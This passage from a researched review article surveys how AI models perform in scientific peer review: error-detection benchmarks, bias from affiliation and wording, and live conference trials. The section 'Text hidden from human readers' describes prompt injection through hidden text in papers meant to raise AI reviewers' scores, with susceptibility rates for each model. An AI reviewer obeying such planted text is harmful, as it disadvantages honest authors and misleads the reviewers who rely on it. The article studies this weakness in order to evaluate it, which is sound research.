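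Two people inspected 35 of the edits and agreed that 22 were errors a reviewer should raise and that nine were too minor. They disagreed about the other four. Both accepted six of the seven correctness errors, but only three of the seven presentation errors and three of the seven significance errors. The final review missed presentation and significance errors most often, and its low detection rates for them may be partly because some were not worth raising. The benchmark does not report false alarms.

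### Errors that authors admitted

The SPOT benchmark, released in May 2025, uses real mistakes from scientific papers. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) started with withdrawn preprints and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss problems in published papers. They kept an error only if the authors had acknowledged it and a reader could find it from the paper alone. This left 91 errors in 83 papers. Of these errors, 32 had led to a retraction and 59 to a correction. The most common were mistakes in equations or proofs (37), duplicated or manipulated images (27), and values that differed between the text, tables and figures (18).

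Ten models received the full text and images and had to list every error and its location. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a detection rate of 21.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each found about 6%. The researchers also measured precision:

*precision = reports that match a known error / all reports*

Of the errors o3 reported, 6.1% matched a known error, or about one in 16. Pooling the results of four o3 runs raised its detection rate to 37.8%, but each run also adds false alarms.

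Son and colleagues counted every unmatched report as a false alarm. To check whether this was fair, they had experts examine the reports by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a few papers in mathematics and materials science. The experts found only one real error that the benchmark had missed, a wrong unit. In a more typical report, o3 mistakenly flagged a contradiction in a chemistry paper that gave the best acid concentration as 0.006 to 0.016 M but used 0.2 M in the experiments. The first figure was for the final mixture and the second for the acid before mixing.

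The assumption is less safe for newer models. In the study of papers on a possible cancer virus, for instance, most of the extra contradictions GPT-5 reported were real, but SPOT's rules would have counted them all as false alarms.

### Google's result on SPOT

A year later, Google reported a much higher detection rate on part of the same benchmark. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested detection of the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) from a single prompt. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

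PAT divides a paper into segments by theme and gives the harder ones more computation. Separate agents then check the segments in depth, with the whole paper as context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch invented papers or theorems. In a pure mathematics paper on Banach spaces, PAT constructed a counterexample to a false claim that the single prompt accepted, and the error invalidated the main theorem.

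Running a model many times would also find more errors, but someone would have to sort through the results. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that, in each run, lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. After ten runs, a person would have to check about 100 possible problems to find one such error.

The detection rates of 21.1% and 89.7%, a year apart, are not directly comparable. The first covers all types of error, including the duplicated images that o3 never found. On equations and proofs alone, o3 reached 62.6% over four pooled runs. Google's scoring was also more lenient. SPOT required the right location as well as the right description, while Google's grader accepted any logically equivalent description. One of the researchers checked each of its grades. The withdrawal notices are also public, so a newer model may have seen some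 of them in training.

The comparison between PAT and the single prompt is better evidence, because the model, papers and grader were the same. But with only 29 errors, either rate could easily be off by ten percentage points.

Google's comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate, and in its surveys more than a third of authors did not rate PAT's feedback as mostly or entirely factual. False alarms matter for the suggestion by Jayaram and colleagues that a preprint server could screen every new paper. They point out that even a single prompt would have caught more than half of these errors before submission, but every paper in their test had an error, and most submissions presumably have no fatal one. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 papers do, and a system detects 90% of those but also wrongly reports a fatal error in 10% of the sound papers. It would flag 18 flawed papers and 98 sound ones. Authors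 could quickly dismiss most false alarms about their own work, but an editor might not be able to.

### Figures the models had not seen

Alharbi's August 2026 audit tested whether models check a paper's text against its figures. He inserted 145 errors into 55 ICLR 2026 submissions and had two open models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review the submissions with and without the figures. He also varied the authors' affiliations, which did not affect error detection.

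When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, while Qwen found less than 30%. Neither model noticed any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy fell as a network got deeper when the tables showed it rising.

The models found fewer errors when they had the figures, and they gave the papers higher scores. They did not reliably check any visual error against its figure, although only nine of the errors could not be found from the text alone. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had not received, even though the review form required "not assessable" in that case. A model can produce a plausible description from captions and the surrounding text, so a comment on a figure does not prove that the model received it.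 This is a particular risk when a reviewer pastes in only the text of a paper.

Alharbi concludes that current language models are unsuitable for checking figures, but the study tested only two models, both weak, which is too little evidence for such a broad claim. Pixtral-Large dates from November 2024, and the same Qwen model found only 0.4% of the errors on SPOT, about a fiftieth of o3's rate.

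SPOT also suggests that figures affect strong and weak models differently. Son and colleagues removed the figures from 48 cases in which the text alone revealed the error. Most models then found more errors, as in Alharbi's audit, but o3's detection rate fell from 34.6% to 25.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell too. These two models, the strongest tested, were apparently using the figures to understand the paper. However, neither found any of SPOT's duplicated figures in four runs, while GPT-4.1 found 44.4%.

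### Why detection rates differ so much

Detection rates in these studies range from almost zero to about 90%, and comparing them across benchmarks explains little because the errors and scoring rules differ. Even the same model can get very different results. In *FLAWS* (2025), GPT-5 identified only 39.1% of inserted errors when it could name ten suspect passages, but with a single prompt it found 61.1% of the correctness errors in the AAAI-26 benchmark.

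Changing one thing at a time is more informative. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, inserted errors into papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics, and tested six models on 24 of the papers. Each model worked either from a single prompt or within OpenAIReview, an open system that reads a paper one passage at a time, comparing each passage with its neighbours and with a running summary of the paper's definitions, equations and claims.

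| Model | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% |

The choice of model made the largest difference, with a gap of 45 points between the best and worst models when each was given a single prompt. OpenAIReview improved every model's results, and with it DeepSeek's small model did almost as well as GPT-5.5 did with a single prompt. The researchers ran all six models without their reasoning mode, so the models may be capable of better results.

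The benefit of working in stages depended on the type of error. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview raised detection of flaws in experimental design or analysis from 67% to 85%, and of false claims from 67% to 83%. For small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign or a different subscript, detection rose only from 45.8% to 47.3%. A running summary helps when a statement conflicts with something many pages earlier, but a wrong sign may be visible within one equation. PAT's large gain on proofs suggests that more computation per passage may help with mathematics, although the errors it was tested on were real and often more serious than a changed subscript.

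The number of comments matters as well. Reviewer3, a commercial system that gives authors only a short list of high-priority comments, found 26.5% of the errors, though it may have detected others and left them out. Five of the six models each found more from a single prompt. The six models in OpenAIReview together found 83.3%, but someone would have to read six sets of comments.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure precision in this test, but user votes on a public version of OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.6, give some evidence of unhelpful comments. Users disliked 283 comments, and a model classified the likely reasons, attributing 38.5% of the dislikes to false alarms and 17.3% to trivial points. These percentages cover only the disliked comments, and users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw.

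Finally, models find more errors when told to look for them. In Alharbi's audit, an instruction to check the abstract's numbers against the tables, and claims about figures against the images, raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. GPT-4 needed similar direction to find the less apparent error in Shah's experiment. SPOT told its models to look for errors from the start, so a vague request doesn't explain its low detection rates. The instruction also affects comparisons with people, because Shah's reviewers were writing ordinary conference reviews and might have caught the blatant error more often if asked to look for mistakes.

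### Importance and novelty

A detection rate gives every error the same weight. In SPOT, a mistake that the authors fixed with a short correction counts as much as one that forced a retraction. A system could therefore score well by finding many small errors and still miss one serious enough to justify retraction. In the AAAI-26 benchmark and the test by Nguyen and colleagues, a model wrote the inserted errors. Models may tend to create mistakes that other models notice, in which case the detection rates would overstate how well systems find the errors that experts care about.

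Lack of novelty is especially hard to test this way because it is rarely confined to a sentence that someone can edit. A paper can be entirely correct and add nothing new to its field. When Nguyen and colleagues compared three AI systems with the official reviews of 70 conference papers, people wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty. The AI systems wrote a larger share of the comments on experiments, claims and mathematics than of comments overall.

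The number of comments an AI reviewer makes gives some indication of a paper's quality. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview made an average of 22 comments on weaker papers and 16 on stronger ones, and the weaker paper received more in 83% of pairs. But the pairs came from opposite extremes, such as highly cited papers and rejected ones, or the papers with the highest and lowest review scores. The results therefore provide little evidence about the borderline submissions on which the two NeurIPS committees so often disagreed.

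## Experiments on bias and manipulation

To test for bias, researchers change one thing in a paper that should not affect the verdict, such as the author's university or the wording, and have the same model review both versions. They leave the science alone, whereas tests with planted errors change it to check whether the reviewer notices. If the scores for the two versions differ by more than they would between two runs on the same version, the change is responsible.

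These experiments can reveal a bias against a group of authors or a weakness that an author can exploit. A model that gives lower scores to papers from little-known universities is biased against the people who work there, and they can do little about it without being dishonest. If a model gives higher scores for certain kinds of wording, anyone can exploit this by rewriting a paper. Removing the authors' names helps with the bias, but authors can still raise their scores by rewriting.

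### University prestige

Human reviewers who can see authors' names often favour famous people and prestigious universities. The best-known evidence from computer science is an experiment by Tomkins and colleagues at the 2017 Web Search and Data Mining conference, which compared reviewers who saw names and affiliations (single-blind review) with reviewers who did not (double-blind review). According to *The present and future of peer review*, the single-blind reviewers also favoured papers from top companies. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have questioned the experiment's design, but that studies in several other fields found similar biases.

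In an early test of a language model, *Affiliation Bias in Peer Review of Abstracts by a Large Language Model* (Von Wedel, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) combined 30 abstracts with 30 affiliations and had GPT-3.5 accept or reject them. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026), acceptance rates for higher- and lower-ranked affiliations differed by 1.7%, much less than the 12.5% found in earlier work on human reviewers. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from different abstracts.

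Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect in *Justice in Judgment*. They attributed 252 ICLR 2025 submissions to invented authors at eight high-ranked and eight low-ranked universities, and had nine models review every version. Most comparisons between a high-ranked and a low-ranked university ended in a tie, but when the ratings differed, the version from the high-ranked university usually scored higher. On papers that ICLR had accepted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite favoured the high-ranked version in 25.2% of comparisons and the low-ranked version in 7.4%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the shares were 1.7% and 1.1%.

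The researchers argue that whole-number ratings can hide a stronger bias. For seven of the models, they also calculated a "soft rating" from the probability that the model assigned to each possible rating:

*soft rating = sum of (each rating × its probability)*

Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a rating of 6 and 40% to a 7. It reports a 6, but its soft rating, the probability-weighted average, is 6.4. If a higher-ranked university raises the probability of a 7 to 45%, the model still reports a 6, but the soft rating rises to 6.45. Ministral 8B gave the high-ranked university a higher whole-number rating in 4.3% of comparisons and a higher soft rating in 68.6%. The second figure is good evidence that the model responds to prestige, but it exaggerates the effect's practical importance because a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of two points.

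Affiliation prestige had a modest effect on decisions even for QwQ 32B, one of the more biased models. It moved 21.4% of rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when they had a high-ranked affiliation and 17.5% when they had a low-ranked one, a difference of about four percentage points.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) paired universities within the same US state so that geography would not affect the result: Harvard with Bridgewater State University, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. Between December 2024 and February 2025, GPT-4o mini assessed ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* under 40 invented names, first as an editor and then as a reviewer. Papers attributed to the less prestigious universities received scores about 1.0% lower from the "editor" and 0.6% lower from the "reviewer". The "reviewer"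 recommended rejecting 7.2% of them, compared with 6.7% of those attributed to the more prestigious universities. The experiment produced 402,500 responses, so these averages are precise, but they cover only ten papers and four universities.

Two studies from 2026 concluded that institutional prestige made no difference. In the transplantation study, five open models guessed which quarter of the journal rankings each of 200 papers came from. The researchers presented every paper in three versions, with no affiliation, a prestigious one and a less prestigious one. The association between affiliation and verdict, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was about 0.1 or less for every model. Alharbi gave 165 ICLR 2026 submissions either no affiliation, a highly ranked one or an invented one that sounded like a small institution. The average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and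 7.38 respectively from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08 from Pixtral-Large.

Neither result is strong evidence that the models are fair. In the transplantation study, the models picked the right quarter 25% to 35% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. The study's "less prestigious" affiliation was also the Walter Reed Army Institute, which is well known in American medicine. Alharbi's two models gave average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 to every group of papers, including clear rejections that human reviewers scored at 3.4. A model that barely responds to a paper's quality may not respond to the author's university either.

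The studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Alharbi's models scored papers from the invented institutions 0.7% to 0.8% lower than those from highly ranked ones, about the same penalty that Howell and colleagues found. Alharbi's differences may be random, but Howell and colleagues had enough responses to detect an effect that small. Prestige most likely had a small effect on most of these models and a larger one on a few, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. None of the five experiments used a model released in 2026, so they provide little evidence about current ones.

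### Country, gender and career

A paper's country of origin can also affect how human readers judge it. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* describes an experiment in which people rated abstracts from high-income and low-income countries on scales from 0 to 100. Abstracts from high-income countries scored 4.5 points higher for relevance and 1.35 points higher for strength of evidence, though the second difference could be due to chance.

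The evidence on models does not separate the effect of country from the effect of institutional prestige. The low-ranked group in *Justice in Judgment* included the University of Gondar in Ethiopia and the University of Lagos in Nigeria, and the invented authors had names matching the country. One Gemini review stated that the Lagos affiliation "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", which could be a reaction to the university, the country or both. A few reviews instead gave slightly more credit to authors from less-known institutions.

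Gender had smaller and less consistent effects. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite tended to rate papers higher under men's names, while GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small tended to favour women's names. Howell and colleagues found average effects of gender and race of at most 0.3%. However, women did worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 1.6 percentage points in rejection recommendations.

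An author's career record had a larger effect. In roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, each of the nine models in *Justice in Judgment* gave higher ratings to an author with 100 publications at leading venues than to an author with none, and rarely did the reverse. Manuscripts don't usually list the author's publications, but grant applications often do, so this bias may matter more to funders than to journals.

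Howell and colleagues recommend hiding authors' identities, and argue that this can work better for models than for people because a model sees only the text it receives. But while they were preparing their study, GPT-4o mini, without internet access, correctly identified who had really written six of the ten papers, apparently because its training data had included earlier versions or news coverage. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent this. In Guo's more recent test, Claude Opus 5.5 named many first authors from titles alone, which suggests that the problem remains.

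Venues can check for bias by running the same request with and without naming the text's source, as AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* suggests in its report on a study of general texts. A reviewer would need to do this several times, because scores also change between identical runs.

### Confident and cautious wording

Double-blind review does not hide an author's writing style. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 submissions in different styles without changing the findings. One version of each paper used confident wording and another used many more hedges, such as "appears" and "tend to". Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10. The table shows how often each version scored higher, and the remaining papers were ties.

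| Reviewer | Confident version higher | Cautious version higher | Average scores (confident / cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 / 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

All six differences are too large to be due to chance. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but rejected the cautious one for 21.0% of papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. Sonnet's scores also agreed with human reviewers' scores better than any other model's did, so good agreement with people does not rule out this bias.

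The effect is mostly a penalty for hedging. All six models scored the cautious versions lower than the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals, so most authors would gain little by making their wording more confident.

The rewriting may not have left the content unchanged. In an example from the researchers' introduction, the confident version describes a method that changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content, and the cautious version has "while seeking to preserve". The cautious wording leaves open whether the method succeeded, and a reviewer could reasonably give a slightly lower score for that. Automated checks found that the versions were very similar in content, but the cautious ones scored lowest for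 factual consistency (0.895 out of 1).

Even so, the result is worrying because authors who state their doubts honestly may lose out to those who don't. Machine learning abstracts already contain fewer words like "may" and "suggest" than they did before language models, and AI reviewers could give authors another reason to remove such words.

The researchers also compared versions written in the styles of native and non-native English speakers. None of the six models showed a significant preference. When the researchers told three of the models to give substantial weight to style, all three favoured the native versions, so the difference in style was noticeable. But the non-native versions were grammatical and good enough to publish, so the experiment does not show how models treat papers with frequent mistakes in English.

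### Rewriting a paper to please the model

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested a way for authors to exploit AI reviewers. They started with 60 ICLR 2026 submissions and an AI review of each. A model rewrote each paper from its source file and review in response to a single request, with no new experiments and no human check. The AI reviewers then scored the new version. Rewriting one paper cost about $0.25.

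The researchers tested all 24 combinations of four requests, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (those two and Claude Sonnet 4.5). On average, the rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. The researchers explicitly told the rewriting model to manipulate the reviewer in only one of the four requests, and nearly every combination produced a significant increase, so the result does not depend on that request. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter, and the GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did.

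An increase of 0.45 points is small for any one paper. In *Style over Substance?*, GPT-5.5's scores for the same paper typically varied by about that much between runs. But random variation helps some authors and hurts others, while rewriting raises scores on average and could move many borderline papers above a threshold.

Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering" and distinguish it from improving clarity. An author who edits for clarity tries to help readers understand the work and checks that the new text is still true. In the experiment, the model revised the paper in response to an AI review, and nobody checked the result. It mostly changed the style, adding both hedges and emphatic words such as "robust" and "strong". Most of the more substantial edits added invented material, including interpretations that the experiments did not support. A reviewer that gives a higher score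 for an unsupported interpretation is making a mistake.

The remaining objection is that some of the rewritten papers may have been clearer and so deserved a somewhat higher score. Baumann and colleagues reply that the process still lacks human oversight, adds no scientific substance and makes papers more alike. These are good reasons to worry about automatic rewriting, but they don't establish how much of the 0.45-point increase was undeserved. To find out, human experts would have to compare the two versions without knowing which was which, and check the new claims against the results. The change in vocabulary doesn't explain the increase, because the rewritten papers contained more hedges, which lowered scores in the other experiment.

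This weakness is more serious in a model than in a person because the same trick works many times. An author who learns what one human reviewer likes gains nothing with the next, but the rewriting raised scores from all three AI reviewers. It also breaks no current conference policy, since authors may openly use AI to improve their writing. Papers written by models may gain a related advantage even when nobody intends to exploit the reviewer. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found in a simulation that AI reviewers scored such papers above those written by people.

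### Novel and unconventional work

Novelty is harder to test in this way. Researchers can't change a paper's novelty without also changing its science, so most of the evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,400 ICLR and NeurIPS papers in which human reviewers gave more weight to novelty and clarity, while models gave more weight to empirical rigour. The transplantation study cites similar work in which models favoured technical excellence over novelty. If this is right, a careful but routine paper would do relatively well with an AI reviewer, and a rough but original one relatively badly.

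Other results are harder to interpret. The models that Li and colleagues tested criticised the originality of a paper's problem more often than human reviewers did, so they do not simply ignore novelty, but this does not show that they judge it well. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's comparison, the models did not rate talks above posters, which suggests that they, like the human reviewers at NeurIPS, have trouble recognising exceptional work.

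Baumann and colleagues warn that AI reviewing could disadvantage unconventional research by rewarding a single style of writing, but they did not measure this. Researchers could test it directly on papers that reviewers once rejected and that later became important, although a model would probably recognise the famous ones and might score them on their later reputation. A fairer test would be to record a model's scores for new papers and check several years later which papers had become important. Until someone does this, the claim that models undervalue original work is plausible but unproven.

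### Text hidden from human readers

Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers by adding text to their papers that human readers do not see. Li and colleagues cite 2025 reports by *Nature* and *The Guardian* of real preprints with hidden text meant to produce favourable reviews. Most conferences forbid this, although organisers have also used hidden text to detect reviewers who rely on a model.

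In May 2026, Li and colleagues reported how twelve models scored the same papers with and without hidden text. The table covers some of the newer models and includes only the papers that each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10. Each range gives the lowest and highest result across the three sets of conference papers.

| Model | Released | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
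| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 74–79% | 63–71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 36–78% | 25–68% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 8–22% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 9–13% | 0–8% |

The results differed widely between companies. Hidden text usually raised a paper's score to 8 with the two Gemini models but rarely did with GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where some of the smaller increases may be ordinary variation between runs. Newer models are not always more resistant. OpenAI's improved a great deal after GPT-4o mini, whose scores rose for up to 96% of papers, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was about as vulnerable as Gemini 2.5 Flash from a year earlier. Of Google's models, Li and colleagues tested only the smaller, faster ones, and the study predates Gemini 4 and GPT-6.

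The written comments can change as well as the score. GPT-5.4 made fewer negative points about roughly a third of the papers when they contained hidden text. The unaltered papers were not reviewed a second time, so it is unclear how much of this difference was due to the hidden text. But if hidden text does remove criticisms, asking the model for comments without a rating would not be enough to protect a conference.

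A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot may therefore unknowingly pass on a manipulated assessment, which disadvantages honest authors competing for the same places. The chatbot may not warn the reviewer. *Beyond Imitation* found that the review system whose scores changed least on average reported the inserted text in only 8 of 50 cases, and treated most of those 8 as severe ethical violations. Although that system's average change was small, its scores for some individual papers changed substantially.

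## Trials at working conferences and journals

Tests on finished papers can show what a model notices or misses, but not what reviewers and authors do with its output. Several conferences have tried AI in live reviewing to find out. The most informative trials randomised which papers or reviewers got the AI, or permission to use it. Reviewers who choose to use a model may be busier or less experienced than those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would mix the model's effect with differences between the people. Random assignment avoids this if the groups are large enough.

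| Trial | What the organisers changed | What they assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Reviewers privately received AI comments on their reviews | Papers, and some individual reviews |
| AAAI 2026 | Every paper in full review received an AI review | Nothing |
| ICML 2026 | Reviewers followed either a ban on language models or a rule allowing limited use | Some papers and some reviewers |
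| NeurIPS 2026 | Reviewers could use a chat tool on the review site | The kind of help available for each paper |

### AI comments on reviews at ICLR 2025

Authors often complain about reviews that give them nothing to act on, such as a bare remark that the work is not novel. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool meant to improve such reviews. It commented on the review, not the paper, and looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers did not want it to suggest new criticisms.

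An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the tool gave the review and the paper to two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each of which listed comments on the review. Further copies merged the lists, removed comments that were wrong or petty, and formatted the rest. Automatic tests then checked, for instance, that the comments did more than repeat the reviewer's words. If the comments failed twice, the tool posted nothing. Processing each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

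The researchers divided the papers at random into three equal groups. The tool covered no reviews in one group, a random half in another and all of them in the third. This assigned 22,467 reviews to feedback and left 22,364 as controls. The tool posted comments on 18,946 of the reviews assigned to feedback. It classed another 2,692 as good enough already, and its comments on the other 829 failed the tests.

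Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments from the tool, compared with 9.4% of the control reviews. This comparison is slightly unfair because it leaves out the reviews in the feedback group on which the tool posted nothing. But even if reviewers had revised none of those, the revision rate for the whole group would have been 22.4%, more than twice the control rate.

Reviews in the feedback group grew by 21 words on average, compared with 7 in the control group. Reviewers who revised after receiving comments added 80 words on average, but they had chosen to revise, so the 14-word difference between the randomised groups is the better estimate of the tool's effect.

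To find out whether the revised reviews were also more informative, two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But all 100 came from reviewers who had received three or four comments and acted on more than 60% of them. The result suggests that taking the advice usually helped, but it doesn't show that the average review improved much. Length may also have influenced the judges. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a NeurIPS experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information.

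One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The tool replied that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2 in one of its tables, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Another reviewer complained that a computer vision paper covered only classification. The tool offered two sample questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. That paper's authors therefore had to answer questions a model had written, although the tool was only supposed to sharpen the reviewer's own points.

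Reviewers used fewer than one in five of the comments they received (12,222 of 69,836, as counted by a model). The tool also rarely pointed out misunderstandings of a paper, because the researchers required it to prove each one with a direct quotation.

Authors' replies to reviews in the feedback group were 6% longer, and the reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, though a longer exchange can also mean more work to settle the same points. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of those with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* says the tool was meant to improve discussion, not to argue for or against papers, so a clear shift in acceptances would have been a bad sign.

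*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 reviewers about the tool and interviews with nine of them, mostly PhD students. On seven-point scales, respondents rated the comments slightly above neutral for relevance (4.51) and were slightly inclined to use such a tool again (4.49). Their ratings of its usefulness did not differ significantly from neutral. There was no sign that the comments made them feel less accountable for their reviews.

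Reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that touched on their judgement of the paper. One respondent reported making "some language changes, but not my decisions". Those who left their reviews unchanged often found the comments redundant or too focused on wording, and more experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. Of the respondents, 56.9% said they had made edits, about twice the rate in the trial. This may be partly because a person reviewing several papers has several chances to revise, and people who had taken the tool seriously were probably also more likely to answer the survey.

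### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

For its 2026 conference, AAAI provided an AI review, labelled as such and without a score, for each of the 22,977 papers in full review. King and Worthington call this the largest such deployment to date.

The reviews came from the staged GPT-5 system, which assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance before drafting and revising a review. In the significance stage, it searched the web for related work, with instructions to ignore preprints. This kept unreviewed claims out of the comparison, but it could make an idea look new when someone had already posted it as a preprint.

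A second OpenAI model, o4-mini, screened each finished review for offensive language, possible bias, missing sections and anything that might reveal the authors' identities. It did not have the paper, so it could not check whether the criticisms were correct. The organisers read every review it flagged. They also checked the 1,356 citations in a random sample of 100 reviews and found only one error, a real paper with the wrong venue. The whole run took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered as a sponsor.

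Every paper in full review received an AI review, so there was no control group to show whether these reviews changed decisions. AAAI had planned from the start to evaluate the pilot through participant feedback. Biswas and colleagues report 5,834 responses to an optional survey, each about a single AI or human review. Respondents rated statements about the review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The AI reviews did better on average on six of nine criteria. The table shows their five largest advantages and the three criteria on which they did worse.

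| Criterion | Difference in average rating | Better reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 | AI |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 | AI |
| Suggestions on presentation | 0.54 | AI |
| Suggestions on research design | 0.49 | AI |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 | AI |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 | Human |
| Not making technical errors | 0.22 | Human |
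| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 | Human |

All these differences are too large to be due to chance, but the people who answered may not be typical. Authors submitted 575 responses about AI reviews, so they responded to at most 2.5% of those reviews. People with strong feelings about AI, or about their own reviews, had more reason to take part. Authors also knew which review came from a model, and that review could not have recommended rejecting their paper.

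The averages have another weakness, because the mix of raters differed between the two kinds of review. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors judge reviews more harshly than committee members do, this would make the human reviews look worse. It cannot explain the whole result, since Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group and found larger differences among authors than among committee members. But it does mean that the table gives only a rough idea of the size of the differences.

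Overall, 53.9% of respondents considered the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. These answers suggest that AI and human reviews complement each other. This fits the expert ratings of *Nature*-family papers, in which AI reviews raised some new points but missed most of the points that any one referee made.

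Only 13.8% of reviewers and senior committee members reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. This is mildly reassuring about automation bias, since people who deferred to the model would presumably have changed their minds more often. However, people do not always notice what has influenced them, and anyone who read the AI review before forming a view had no earlier opinion to change. The survey also does not show whether the changes improved the evaluations.

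Respondents also left 320 usable written comments. They most often praised the reviews for turning criticisms into concrete revisions. The most common complaint was poor assessment of novelty, significance and impact, followed by complaints about minor points and length. A similar survey on the usefulness and accuracy of AI reviews is part of the 2026 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026).

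### A ban against limited use at ICML 2026

ICML's trial compared a ban on reviewers using language models with a permissive policy that allowed help with comprehension and prose. Authors could insist on the ban and reviewers could state a preference, so the organisers randomly assigned a policy only where both were acceptable.

They randomised twice to answer two questions. To learn how a ban affects a paper's chances, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed the permissive policy and randomly assigned 10% of them (1,686) to the ban. All reviewers of those papers had to work without a model. The other 15,191 papers could have reviewers under either policy.

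To test how a ban affects an individual's reviews, the organisers used reviewers who had no preference and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive policy. They assigned 1,008 of them to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. At least one reviewer from each group assessed each of 940 papers, so differences between papers could not explain differences between the groups' reviews of those papers.

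The table gives the results of the first comparison.

| Outcome | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

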